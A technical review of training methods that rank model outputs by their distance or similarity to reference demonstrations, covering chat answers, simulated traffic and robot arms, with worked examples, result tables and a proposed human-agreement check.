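Suppose the question comes with an email thread in which someone moves the meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. One sample's reasoning includes the change and another's omits it. After "The meeting is on", the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. If the other words are equally probable in both cases, the correct reasoning makes the reference 18 times as probable. The model would have written "12" instead of "noon", but the unfamiliar wording lowers both scores equally.

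However, the wording is harmless only if both pieces of reasoning affect its probability equally. Suppose the correct reasoning mentions "12" and the model then gives "noon" a probability of only 0.04, while the mistaken reasoning mentions "noon" and raises its probability to 0.9. The two words together then have a probability of 0.036 after the correct reasoning and 0.045 after the mistaken reasoning, so the mistaken reasoning scores higher. A long reference has many such incidental words, so the measure suits short factual answers better than essays.

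The measure also can't rank answers from a model that doesn't reason first, because every sample gets the same score when there is no reasoning between the question and the reference. And since the score depends only on the reasoning, it doesn't drop when a model reasons correctly and then writes "Thursday".

### Similarity as a reward

Zhao and colleagues built a training method, RefAlign, on BERTScore. The model writes *K* answers to a question, and each gets a reward of

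$$R(y, y^*) = \left(1 + \frac{1}{C + |y|}\right) R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*)$$

where |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens and *C* is a constant. The first factor favours short answers, which recall alone does not, since a longer answer has more tokens to match. It is a weak correction. For answers of 100 tokens or more, it adds at most 1%.

Training makes answers with an above-average reward more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to their distance from the average. In the safety experiment, *K* was mostly 2, so the method was very similar to training on a preference pair. The better answer is above the average by exactly as much as the worse one is below it. Unlike training on ordinary pairs, the method retains the size of the gap between the two rewards, up to a cap of 0.1.

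To check that similarity was a sensible reward, Zhao and colleagues first used it only to choose between answers. For each of 600 prompts from three datasets, a chat model wrote three answers, and the researchers added a fourth that was rejected or meaningless. BERTScore and a reward model trained on preferences each picked the best of the four, and GPT-4o compared their picks. With answers from the chat model Zephyr-7B, GPT-4o rated BERTScore's pick better in 23.8% of cases, the reward model's better in 27.2%, and the rest as ties. With answers from Mistral-7B, the figures were 20.2% and 26.3%. Zhao and colleagues report that BERTScore won or tied about 70% of the time, but the reward model did so in 76% to 80% of cases. Meteor, an older overlap measure, did clearly worse, winning 13.8% of cases against the reward model's 36.3% with Zephyr's answers.

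They suggest that similarity works because good and bad answers are usually very different. In about 112,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average BERTScore between the two answers was 0.054, on a scale where random sentences score about 0. Pairs like A and B are apparently rare in that data, but they may be more common among several samples from one well-trained model, which tend to resemble each other more.

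In the safety experiment, every question had two reference answers, one chosen for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The program calculated a reward for each and gave harmlessness four times the weight. The models, trained from Alpaca-7B, answered 83 inappropriate questions, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Beaver-v3.0, a model trained in three rounds with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model won and lost against Beaver when trained with two samples per question.

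| Measure and source of the reference answers | Harmlessness: won | Lost | Helpfulness: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 16.9 | 63.9 | 13.3 | 75.9 |
| BERTScore, answers from the safety dataset | 14.5 | 74.7 | 38.6 | 44.6 |
| BERTScore, answers from Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2 | 28.9 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| Meteor, answers from Llama-3.3-70B | 28.9 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 52.4 |
| EmbedLlama, answers from Llama-3.3-70B | 20.5 | 60.2 | 22.0 | 57.3 |

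With the same references, BERTScore did far better than Meteor or EmbedLlama, a measure based on sentence embeddings from a Llama model. EmbedLlama is only one embedding measure, and not a recent one, so its result is weak evidence about whole-text similarity in general. The choice of measure mattered more than the source of the references for helpfulness, but less for harmlessness. When the references were answers from the dataset, some of which Zhao and colleagues describe as low in quality, training did not improve harmlessness. The win over Beaver may therefore be due in large part to imitating a strong 70-billion-parameter model, and not only to using BERTScore in place of a reward model.

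### Comparing one step at a time

A long solution can differ from an expert's in many harmless ways, such as the order of the steps. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by comparing single steps. They took 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that serves as the expert here. They divided each solution at its numbered steps. In training, the model sees the question and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. The program compares only that step with the expert's, using

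$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

*T* is the combined length of the two steps, and *M* is the total length of their matching blocks. The program finds these blocks by locating the longest continuous stretch that the steps share, then repeating the search to the left and right of it. An output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. The model's reasoning is not compared with anything, so the model can be rewarded for taking the same next step as the expert without thinking like the expert.

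The fault in the meeting example also occurs with shorter texts. Suppose the expert's next step is "Subtract 2x from both sides". The mistaken step "Subtract 3x from both sides" matches four of its words, and the two steps have ten words in total, so the reward is 0.8. "Move 2x to the left" is correct but gets 0.2. However, when the earlier steps are fixed, there are fewer good ways to continue, so a good step is more likely to resemble the expert's. Deng and colleagues found that also giving the model the title of the next step improved results further, which fits this explanation.

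They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and tested it on four sets of competition-level questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitation of the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Similarity to the expert's whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to single steps | 27.6 |
| Similarity to single steps, then reward for a correct final answer | 28.3 |

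Single steps score only slightly higher than whole solutions, and the gap may be smaller than reported. The stated average for single steps is 27.6, but the seven individual results average 26.9. The other rows' results match their stated averages, so there is probably a misprint.

A filter made a larger difference. During training, Deng and colleagues discarded steps on which all the model's attempts got nearly the same reward. Without this filter, the average fell to 24.7, no better than before training. When attempts are about equally similar to the expert's step, the small differences in reward seem to be mostly noise, as with traffic samples at nearly equal distances from a recording.

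Step-by-step comparison should work best where there is little room for paraphrase, as with computer commands. Deng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 134,000 steps from 5,000 successful software repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward covered only the command the model issued. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test, up from 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which started from the same model and learned by imitation, fixed 8.4%, although it learned from different demonstrations.

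Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a model already able to write sensible ones. They leave comparing similarity functions to future work, so it isn't known whether BERTScore, for example, would do better than matching blocks.

### A scorer trained on ratings

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, argue that ROUGE and BERTScore follow human judgement poorly on long answers because they miss qualities such as clarity and relevance. Their alternative, PrefBERT, is a network with 150 million parameters that learns how to compare an answer with a reference. It reads both texts together, condenses them into a list of numbers *h*, and predicts a quality score between 0 and 1:

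$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned along with the rest of the network. The training data is about 19,000 answers, each with a reference and a rating *s* from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as human. Training minimizes the squared error between the prediction and (*s* − 1)/4.

PrefBERT could rank B above A, because a network that reads both texts together can learn that a single changed word makes an answer wrong. Whether it learns this depends on how often its training data contains such errors with low ratings. One of the two sources of that data, the MOCHA dataset, includes ratings of answers for correctness.

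Li and colleagues compared the scorers indirectly. They trained a small chat model with each one as the reward, then judged that model's answers. The questions came from three datasets whose long answers average 185 words. GPT-4 rated the answers to all the test questions from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated the answers to 150 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Scorer used to train the 3-billion-parameter model | GPT-4's average rating | Human average rating | Share of answers that people rated 4 or 5 |
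|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% |

PrefBERT comes first in every column, but its lead varies widely. It is about half a point ahead of the two older measures in GPT-4's ratings, and only 0.05 ahead of ROUGE-L in the average human rating. That human average can't be right as printed, because 3.36 is lower than the PrefBERT model's rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). The separate ratings suggest a lead of about a third of a point over both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The raters had also developed PrefBERT, so an independent test would be more convincing, even though the model names were hidden.

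### Asking a language model to compare

A chat model can also compare the texts. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the RefMatch prompt has a model judge which of two answers is more similar to the reference in meaning and style. The RefEval prompt has the model judge which answer better follows the user's request, using the reference to check facts. RefEval is the most direct fix for the meeting example, because a competent judge checking facts should notice the wrong day.

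Shi and colleagues tested 11 models as judges on five datasets of human preferences, using reference answers written by GPT-4o. On average, the judges picked the same answer as people in 77.7% of cases with RefMatch and 79.1% with RefEval. Agreement was 73.7% with the researchers' own instructions and no reference, and 74.0% with an earlier prompt that supplied the reference but said little about how to use it. The reference therefore seems to help mainly when the judge has clear instructions for using it.

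They then compared several of these measures in the same training procedure. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 requests, at a cost of about 40 dollars. Two small models first learned to imitate these references, then wrote five answers to each request. Each measure was used to pick the best and worst of the five, and the model was trained on that pair with a direct preference method. In the rows with a judge, the small model itself was the judge. The scores come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a strong language model compares the answers with GPT-4's.

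| What picked the best and worst answers | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (after imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with a reference (RefEval) | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
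| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Even ROUGE, which would choose the wrong day in the meeting example, produced pairs that improved both models on both benchmarks. BERTScore did better than ROUGE in three of the four columns. Both helped much less than the judge with a reference, which matched or beat the trained reward model in almost every case. But the judge is slower because it has to compare every pair among the five answers, which comes to ten comparisons per request and 600,000 in total.

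The judge also applies preferences that are not in the demonstrations. Without a reference, it raised scores by 11.6 to 16.3 points over imitation alone, and the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6. Most of the improvement therefore came from the small model's existing standards for a good answer and from the researchers' instructions, which included a preference for brief responses.

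## Turning distances into preference pairs and training on them

Every measure so far gives each sample a distance or score. To train on these values, a designer has to decide which samples to pair, which pairs are too close in value to use, and what loss to apply to the rest.

### Choosing the pairs

Six samples of one drive might lie at distances of 2.0, 2.1, 3.5, 8.0, 11.0 and 11.2 from the recording. They form 15 possible pairs, and in two of these the distances are so close that the order means little. One way to avoid such near-ties is to pair only the two nearest samples with the two farthest, which gives 2.0 over 11.2 and 2.1 over 11.0. Another is to drop every pair whose distances differ by less than a threshold. A threshold of 1 leaves 13 pairs, including 3.5 over 8.0, which the first method would miss.

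For each traffic scene, Tian and Goel treat the 16 of 64 samples nearest to the recording as preferred and the 16 farthest as rejected, which gives 16 pairs. The middle 32 samples and almost all of the 2,016 possible pairs go unused. Every scene contributes the same number of pairs, whereas with a fixed threshold most pairs would come from crowded scenes, because a scene's distance is a sum over its road users. But the rule also takes 16 pairs from a scene in which all 64 samples are about equally far from the recording, and the labels on those pairs are mostly noise.

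Luu and colleagues draw random pairs of stretches of robot behaviour (10,000 for Lift, 20,000 for Can and 30,000 for each of the other three tasks) and discard a pair if the difference between its two gains in progress is below a threshold. Raising the threshold made the remaining labels agree more often with the simulator's own reward, but left fewer of them. Success after training peaked at a threshold of 0.6 and fell sharply at 0.95, even though nearly all the labels were correct by then. Most gains lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.95 usually means that one stretch raised the progress score from almost 0 to almost 1 while the other barely raised it. Such pairs are easy to label, but they are rare and leave out most of the finer distinctions.

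For each task, the main experiments used the highest threshold among 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 that kept at least 1,000 pairs for Lift and Can, or 5,000 for the others. This rule only requires counting pairs, so it would also work on a real robot with no simulator to check the labels. The thresholds don't carry over to other set-ups, because the size of the gains depends on the encoder and on how quickly the score falls with distance. In the GR00T trial, a threshold of 0.1 kept 47,878 of 100,000 pairs.

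The two stretches in a robot pair come from different moments of different runs, but the derivation of ordinary direct preference training requires both outputs to share a situation, so that the term depending on the situation cancels. Both studies therefore use a variant called contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues published in 2023. It assumes that a judge prefers the stretch whose actions were better choices in the states where the robot took them, so a stretch gets no credit for starting in a good position.

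A gain in progress is an imperfect measure of how well a robot acts. A robot that already holds the can may gain more in the next 100 steps than one that still has to reach for it, even if both act equally well. Comparing only stretches that start from nearly the same score, as in the GR00T trial, reduces this unfairness.

### The contrastive loss

For a preferred stretch *w* and a rejected stretch *l*, each *L* steps long, training minimises

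$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability the model being trained gives action *a* in state *s*, and π_ref is the starting model's probability for the same action. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The constant γ is at most 1 and makes later steps count slightly less, while α sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities.

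The table shows one pair of three-step drives. Each entry gives an action's probability before and after some training, along with the logarithm of their ratio.

| Step | Preferred drive | Log ratio | Rejected drive | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.20 → 0.10 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Sum | | 1.10 | | −1.39 |

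With γ = 1, the bracket is 1.10 + 1.39, or about 2.48. With α = 0.5, the model's implied probability that the first drive is better is σ(1.24) = 0.78, and the loss is −log 0.78 = 0.25. Before training, all the ratios were 1, so the implied probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. If the model had changed by the same amount in the wrong direction, the loss would be 1.50.

Long behaviours need a small α. A traffic scene with 128 road users and 80 steps contains 10,240 actions. If training made each action in the preferred scene 0.1% more probable and each action in the rejected scene 0.1% less probable, the bracket would already be about 20. With α = 1, the loss would then be practically zero and the pair would have almost no further effect on training, although the model had hardly changed. With α = 0.05, the implied probability would be 0.74, so the model could still learn from the pair.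 Luu and colleagues set α to 0.015 for GR00T.

Tian and Goel apply the same loss to all the road users in a scene at once. Their printed formula has a sign error that makes it maximise the negative logarithm. This would make the preferred samples less probable, but their training made them more probable.

The robot policies need a further adjustment because they don't output a probability for each action. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps to produce a sequence of actions, whose exact probability is difficult to calculate. Luu and colleagues instead add noise to the actions in a stretch and measure how well the network predicts that noise. They treat a lower error than the starting policy's as a substitute for a higher probability. This also works for flow-matching policies, a related type that learns the direction in which to move from noise towards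 an action. For GR00T, which uses a flow-matching network, Luu and colleagues gave the rejected stretch only a quarter of the weight and capped the contribution of each step. They don't explain this, but the error on rejected actions can grow without limit, so an uncapped loss could keep rewarding the policy for getting worse at them.

### Results on simulated traffic

Tian and Goel trained the same starting model for another 200,000 steps in several ways. The displacement error in the table is for whichever of the 32 simulations was closest to the recording, so lower is better.

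| Further training | Overall realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by displacement | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Imitation of the samples nearest by displacement | 0.715 | 1.392 |
| Imitation of the samples nearest by optimal transport | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| Pairs ranked by optimal transport | 0.739 | 1.413 |

The two rows with pairs differ only in the ranking. Ranking by displacement brought the simulations closer to the recorded paths but made them less realistic, while ranking by optimal transport made them more realistic but moved them further from those paths. This supports the earlier finding that a small displacement error is weak evidence of realism once a model drives reasonably well. It also confirms that training improves whatever measure produced the labels. The transport distance had an advantage here because it uses the same features as the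 realism score.

Tian and Goel give no margin of error. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues later ran an experiment on the same benchmark in *RLFTSim* (2026) and found a standard error of about 0.0003 from the variation between test scenes. The gain of 0.018 is far larger, but a second training run might still have given a rather different result.

The transport ranking was much less useful when the model was trained to imitate the preferred samples, which raised realism by only 0.002. Tian and Goel explain the gap by tracking the probability of the preferred and rejected samples during training. Imitation made both groups more probable, whereas training on pairs made the preferred samples more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

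Imitating a good sample can also make a bad one more likely, because samples from one model have much in common. Suppose two drives both begin by pulling out from behind the van, which the model does with probability 0.5. The good drive then leaves a wide gap and the bad one a narrow gap, each with probability 0.4, so both drives start at 0.20. Imitating the good drive might raise the probability of pulling out to 0.7 and of the wide gap to 0.5, and lower that of the narrow gap to 0.35. The good drive's probability rises to 0.35, but the bad drive's also rises, to about 0.25. When the model is trained on the two drives as a pair, pulling out appears in both sums of the loss and cancels, so only the choice of gap matters.

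Tian and Goel describe their 1-million-parameter model as comparable to much larger ones. The larger models in their table are BehaviorGPT (3 million parameters), which scored 0.747, SMART (102 million), at 0.761, and Trajeglish (35 million), at 0.721. The Trajeglish row contains an error, because its scores for motion, interaction and keeping to the road are identical to those of Tian and Goel's trained model, but that model's total is 0.739. Ahmadi and colleagues list Trajeglish at 0.417 for motion and 0.785 for interaction, close to the printed values, so the mistake is probably in the score for keeping to the road.

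The best models now score about 0.786, but the scoring changed in 2025. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the new version added a measure of running red lights and counts time to collision differently. Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated the older results with the 2025 weights, which put BehaviorGPT at 0.764 and Trajeglish at 0.741, each almost 0.02 above the figure in Tian and Goel's table. A similar shift would put Tian and Goel's model at around 0.757. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit to the leaderboards, according to its *Challenges* page.

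*AutoWorld* (2026) lists four of the recent leaders within 0.001 of each other: its own model at 0.7865, DecompGAIL at 0.7864, SMART-R1 at 0.7858 and RLFTSim at 0.7857. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their RLFTSim model, but they assume every model obeys traffic lights perfectly, which adds about 0.001 to each score. AutoWorld learned by imitation alone, while the other three used some form of reinforcement learning. According to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), imitation models dominate the top of the leaderboard. None of the four leaders trained on pairs ranked by distance, so whether such pairs would still help a model that starts at 0.78 is untested. Tian and Goel expect they would, and attribute their own lower score to the small size of their starting model.

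A different use of distance has helped models of that standard. At every step of CAT-K training, the model considers its most probable next actions, takes the one that keeps it closest to the recording, and learns to imitate that choice. In *AutoWorld*'s comparison, CAT-K scored 0.7846 and SMART, the model it builds on, scored 0.7814. By contrast, Tian and Goel's model became slightly less realistic when it imitated whole samples with a small displacement. Correcting every step may work better because the simulation stays close to the recording, so the recorded driver's next move stays relevant.

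### Always preferring the demonstration

Tian and Goel also compared their ranking with a simpler rule, under which the demonstration is always preferred. For this rule, they paired the demonstration in each scene with 16 samples from the starting model, so both methods had the same number of pairs.

| Pairs | Overall realism | Displacement error | Sample pairs ordered as by the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
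| Samples ranked by optimal transport | 0.739 | 1.413 | 0.84 |
| Demonstration over sample | 0.720 | 1.539 | 0.52 |

The last column shows how often the trained model gave the higher probability to the sample that was nearer by Tian and Goel's own distance. This measure favours their method, which trained on exactly this kind of ordering, while the other model never saw two samples compared. Guessing would score 0.5, so the 0.84 shows that their model learned the ranking, and the 0.52 shows that the simple rule did not also teach it. Neither figure shows that the ranking is good. The realism scores are better evidence, and they show no improvement from the simple rule, which ended 0.001 below the starting model.

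Part of the reason is that the model had already learned to imitate the recordings. Before preference training began, it gave them much higher probability than any of its samples, so it already ordered most of these pairs correctly. Further training made the recordings more probable but barely changed the probabilities of the good and bad samples. The model draws samples when it runs, so its performance depends on how it divides probability among them.

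Tian and Goel's other explanation is that the rule teaches the wrong differences. Their evidence is the network described earlier, which distinguished recorded traffic from simulated traffic largely by smoothness and so ranked a smooth scene with stuck vehicles above a more human-like one with zigzag paths. Real cars can't zigzag from one tenth of a second to the next, but the motion model can generate such paths. Smoothness is therefore an easy way to recognise a human drive, and once a network relies on it, learning to detect subtler faults, such as leaving the road, helps little.

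This evidence is only suggestive, because the network was not the motion model and the scores come from a single illustrated pair of scenes. Such a network can also be more useful when it trains alongside the model. DecompGAIL, which scored 0.7864, is one of a family of methods that train the model to produce paths the network can't distinguish from expert ones, while the network keeps training to distinguish them. Once the model's paths become smooth, the network has to rely on some other difference. Tian and Goel avoided this approach because it is resource-intensive and often unstable.

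They also tested the simple rule for only one round. SPIN, the language-model method based on this rule, accumulated its reported gains over several rounds, with new rejected answers each time. The test is therefore good evidence that one round of the rule does little for this traffic model, but weaker evidence against running it for several rounds, as SPIN does.

Demonstrations can still be useful in the pairs. Luu and colleagues included them, and their robots learned much less without them. In their method, however, a segment of a rollout can rank above a segment of a demonstration if it makes more progress. Their policies also failed about 60% of the time at the start, so they probably still had more to learn from the demonstrations.

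### Results on robot arms

Luu and colleagues compared their method with other ways of using the same demonstrations and rollouts. Imitating all of them helped little and sometimes made the policy worse, as one would expect when more than half the rollouts are failures. Imitating only the demonstrations and the successful rollouts requires knowing which rollouts succeeded, which Luu and colleagues got from the simulator. This still did less well on average than training on the preference pairs, which didn't require that information.

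The most informative comparison kept the training method but took the labels from the simulator's true reward. On Lift, Can and Square, where the simulator rewards partial progress, labels from demonstrations did about as well as those from the true reward, except with the flow-matching policy on Square. On Transport and Tool Hang, labels from demonstrations gave better results, because the simulator rewards only success on those tasks and most pairs of stretches therefore get the same reward. A label based on progress can still distinguish a stretch in which the robot has picked up the hammer from one in which it has not.

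The experiment with GR00T N1.7 tested the method on a much larger model and with far less data. The benchmark, LIBERO-10, has ten tasks in which a simulated arm follows a written instruction and completes two steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. One model learned all ten tasks together from 50 demonstrations. It then made 200 rollouts, of which 75 succeeded. For each task, half the candidate pairs contained a demonstration and a rollout, and the other half contained two rollouts. The table shows the average success rate and the rates on five of the tasks.

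| Task | Before | Imitating successful rollouts and demonstrations | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce into a basket | 18.0 | 37.3 | 64.7 |
| Soup and cream cheese into a basket | 40.0 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Two mugs onto two plates | 64.0 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Book into the back of a desk organiser | 53.3 | 72.7 | 58.7 |
| Two coffee pots onto a stove | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Average of all ten | 50.5 | 64.8 | 72.1 |

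Training on pairs did best on seven of the ten tasks, and its average was 7.3 points above imitation's. The standard deviation was 3.6 over three rounds of testing, each with 50 attempts per task. Training on pairs had the advantage of using the 125 failed rollouts, which imitation had to discard. In some of these rollouts, the robot completed the first step before failing at the second, and training on pairs could reward the completed step.

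But imitation was much better at placing the book. Luu and colleagues don't explain why, but the result shows that knowing which runs succeeded can be more useful than an estimate of progress. Neither method helped with the coffee pots, the only task on which no rollout had succeeded. The pairs included the five demonstrations of that task as preferred examples, so ranking them above failed attempts was not enough to teach the model a task it could hardly ever do.

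### Using the distance as a reward instead

Distances could also be used as rewards for reinforcement learning instead of being turned into pairs, with smaller distances earning higher rewards. Tian and Goel considered this but decided against it because solving so many transport problems during training would take too much computation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the more general point that direct methods need less computation than reinforcement learning.

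The main argument for a reward is that the model keeps getting feedback on its current outputs. Pairs from the starting model show that model's faults, but once training has corrected them, the model may have new ones that appear in none of the pairs. Ahmadi and colleagues make this objection to Tian and Goel's method, and add that the method wastes samples because it draws many and trains on only some of them.

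Their alternative trains a traffic model directly on the benchmark's realism score. The score applies to a whole group of simulations, so they had to work out how much each simulation contributes. They remove one simulation at a time and calculate the score of the others, then set

$$\text{reward}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{score without } j \;-\; \text{score without } i$$

With four simulations, the group's scores after removing each one in turn might be 0.70, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.75, which average 0.73. Removing the first lowers the score most, so its reward is +0.03. The fourth gets −0.02 because the group is better without it. This reward depends on the other simulations, unlike a distance to the recording. A simulation can get a higher reward for showing something plausible that is absent from the others than for being another near-copy of the same drive.

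Ahmadi and colleagues trained the same starting model, SMART-tiny, with several rewards.

| Reward | Overall realism |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.7804 |
| Small displacement from the recording | 0.7801 |
| Avoiding collisions and staying on the road | 0.7786 |
| Both of the above | 0.7803 |
| Realism score of each simulation by itself | 0.7821 |
| Contribution to the group's realism score | 0.7830 |

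Displacement worked no better as a reward than it had for ranking pairs, so changing the training method did not make up for a poor measure. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that once a simulated car has left the recorded path, returning to it abruptly may not be the most realistic behavior. The realism score did help, but by only 0.0026, and the model was tested on the same score it had trained on. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism and that models may have stopped improving on it because of its flaws.

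Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, also used the realism score as a reward to train SMART-R1. They subtracted 0.77 from each score, so training makes the model's actions more probable when they score above 0.77 and less probable when they score below it. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Reinforcement learning can still make a model lose some of what it learned from the recordings, so they followed it with more imitation training. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, the highest on the leaderboard when they submitted it.

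None of these experiments used the same distance both as a reward and to make preference pairs for the same model, so they don't show which works better. The drawbacks of a reward are clearer. It requires new samples throughout training, which is practical in a traffic simulator but slow and possibly dangerous with a real robot. When Luu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with success as the reward, it did much worse than training on pairs with about the same number of rollouts. Flaws in the distance also matter more when it is used as a reward, because the model can find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reasons. Time warping, for example, was good enough to rank existing robot runs but almost useless as a reward.

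Pairs are therefore the safer choice when samples are hard to generate, when the starting model already behaves well some of the time, or when the designer doesn't fully trust the distance. Using the distance as a reward makes more sense when samples are easy to generate and the distance stays reliable on behaviour that the starting model never produced. A designer can also train on pairs, draw new samples from the improved model, rank those and train again. Neither the traffic study nor the robot-arm study tried a second round, which would replace outdated pairs without requiring new distances at every training step.

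## Testing the ranking against human judgement

Training on pairs makes a model follow the ranking that produced them, even if people would order the samples differently. A few hundred human choices are enough for a first check of the ranking. It is best to collect them before training, when little work has been wasted on a bad distance measure.

### A test to run before training

The test starts with a random draw of pairs, made by the same rule that will produce the training pairs. If training will use only the nearest samples against the farthest, the test should too, because those pairs are easier to order than random ones. People then see the two samples in random order, without their distances, and choose the better one. The agreement rate *p* is the share of pairs on which the person and the ranking choose the same sample. With *n* pairs, its 95% margin of error is about

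$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Pairs judged | Margin at 75% agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.9 |

Fifty pairs can show that a useful ranking is better than chance, but they are too few to distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Three hundred pairs from ten street scenes provide less information than three hundred pairs from 300 scenes, because one odd recording can make thirty pairs unreliable.

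People will have no preference on some pairs, and dropping those pairs makes the ranking look more accurate. Suppose people have no preference on 40 of 200 pairs, and the ranking matches their choice on 128 of the other 160. Agreement is 80% on those 160 pairs, but 74% on all 200 if each undecided pair counts as half a match. The 74% figure is closer to the accuracy of the labels used in training, since the ranking will label the undecided pairs too.

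An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a trivial rule would agree with people. The obvious rule is to prefer the longer answer for text, and the smoother or faster run for movement. If people choose the smoother of two drives 73% of the time, a transport distance that matches their choices 75% of the time may add almost nothing to the smoothness rule.

The ranking and the smoothness rule should be tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they differ show which one agrees with people more often. Suppose that on 200 pairs the ranking matches people's choices 150 times and the smoothness rule 140 times. If the two make the same choice on 170 pairs, the difference comes from the other 30, where the ranking was right 20 times and the smoothness rule 10 times. If each were equally likely to be right when they differ, the ranking would still be right on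 20 or more of those 30 pairs about 5% of the time, so its lead is suggestive at best.

The upper limit is harder to find, because people disagree with each other. If two judges make the same choice on a share *a* of the pairs, the best possible ranking would match a single judge on a share between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If *a* is 68%, the limit lies between 68% and 80%. It is 68% if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, because no ranking can match more than half the judges on an evenly split pair. It is 80% if every pair divides people four to one, because a ranking that always sides with the majority matches four judges in five. A ranking can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Estimating *a* requires at least two people to judge some of the same pairs.

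### Chat answers

Chang and colleagues ran much of this test on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users ask two anonymous chat models a question and pick the better answer. They removed ties and very short or long texts, which left 889 pairs. They then had several language models write reference answers to the same questions, and ranked the answer with the higher BLEU score in each pair as the better one.

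| Rule for choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

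With 889 pairs, the 74.2% figure has a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. BLEU's lead over the length rule is 81 pairs, or about 9 points, which is too large to be chance. Even if the two rules had never been wrong on the same pair, the margin of error on that lead would be only about 5 points.

It is less certain that the larger reward model is better than BLEU. The gap between them is 3.4 points. If they made different choices on a quarter of the pairs, the margin of error on that gap would be about 3.3 points, just small enough to rule out chance. If they differed on a third, it would be about 3.8, and the gap could be due to chance. The paper also gives two figures for this reward model, 77.6% in the results and 75.6% in the introduction. With the lower figure, BLEU would be only 1.4 points behind. With either figure, BLEU came close to networks trained on human preferences,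 though it is a formula that counts word sequences. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

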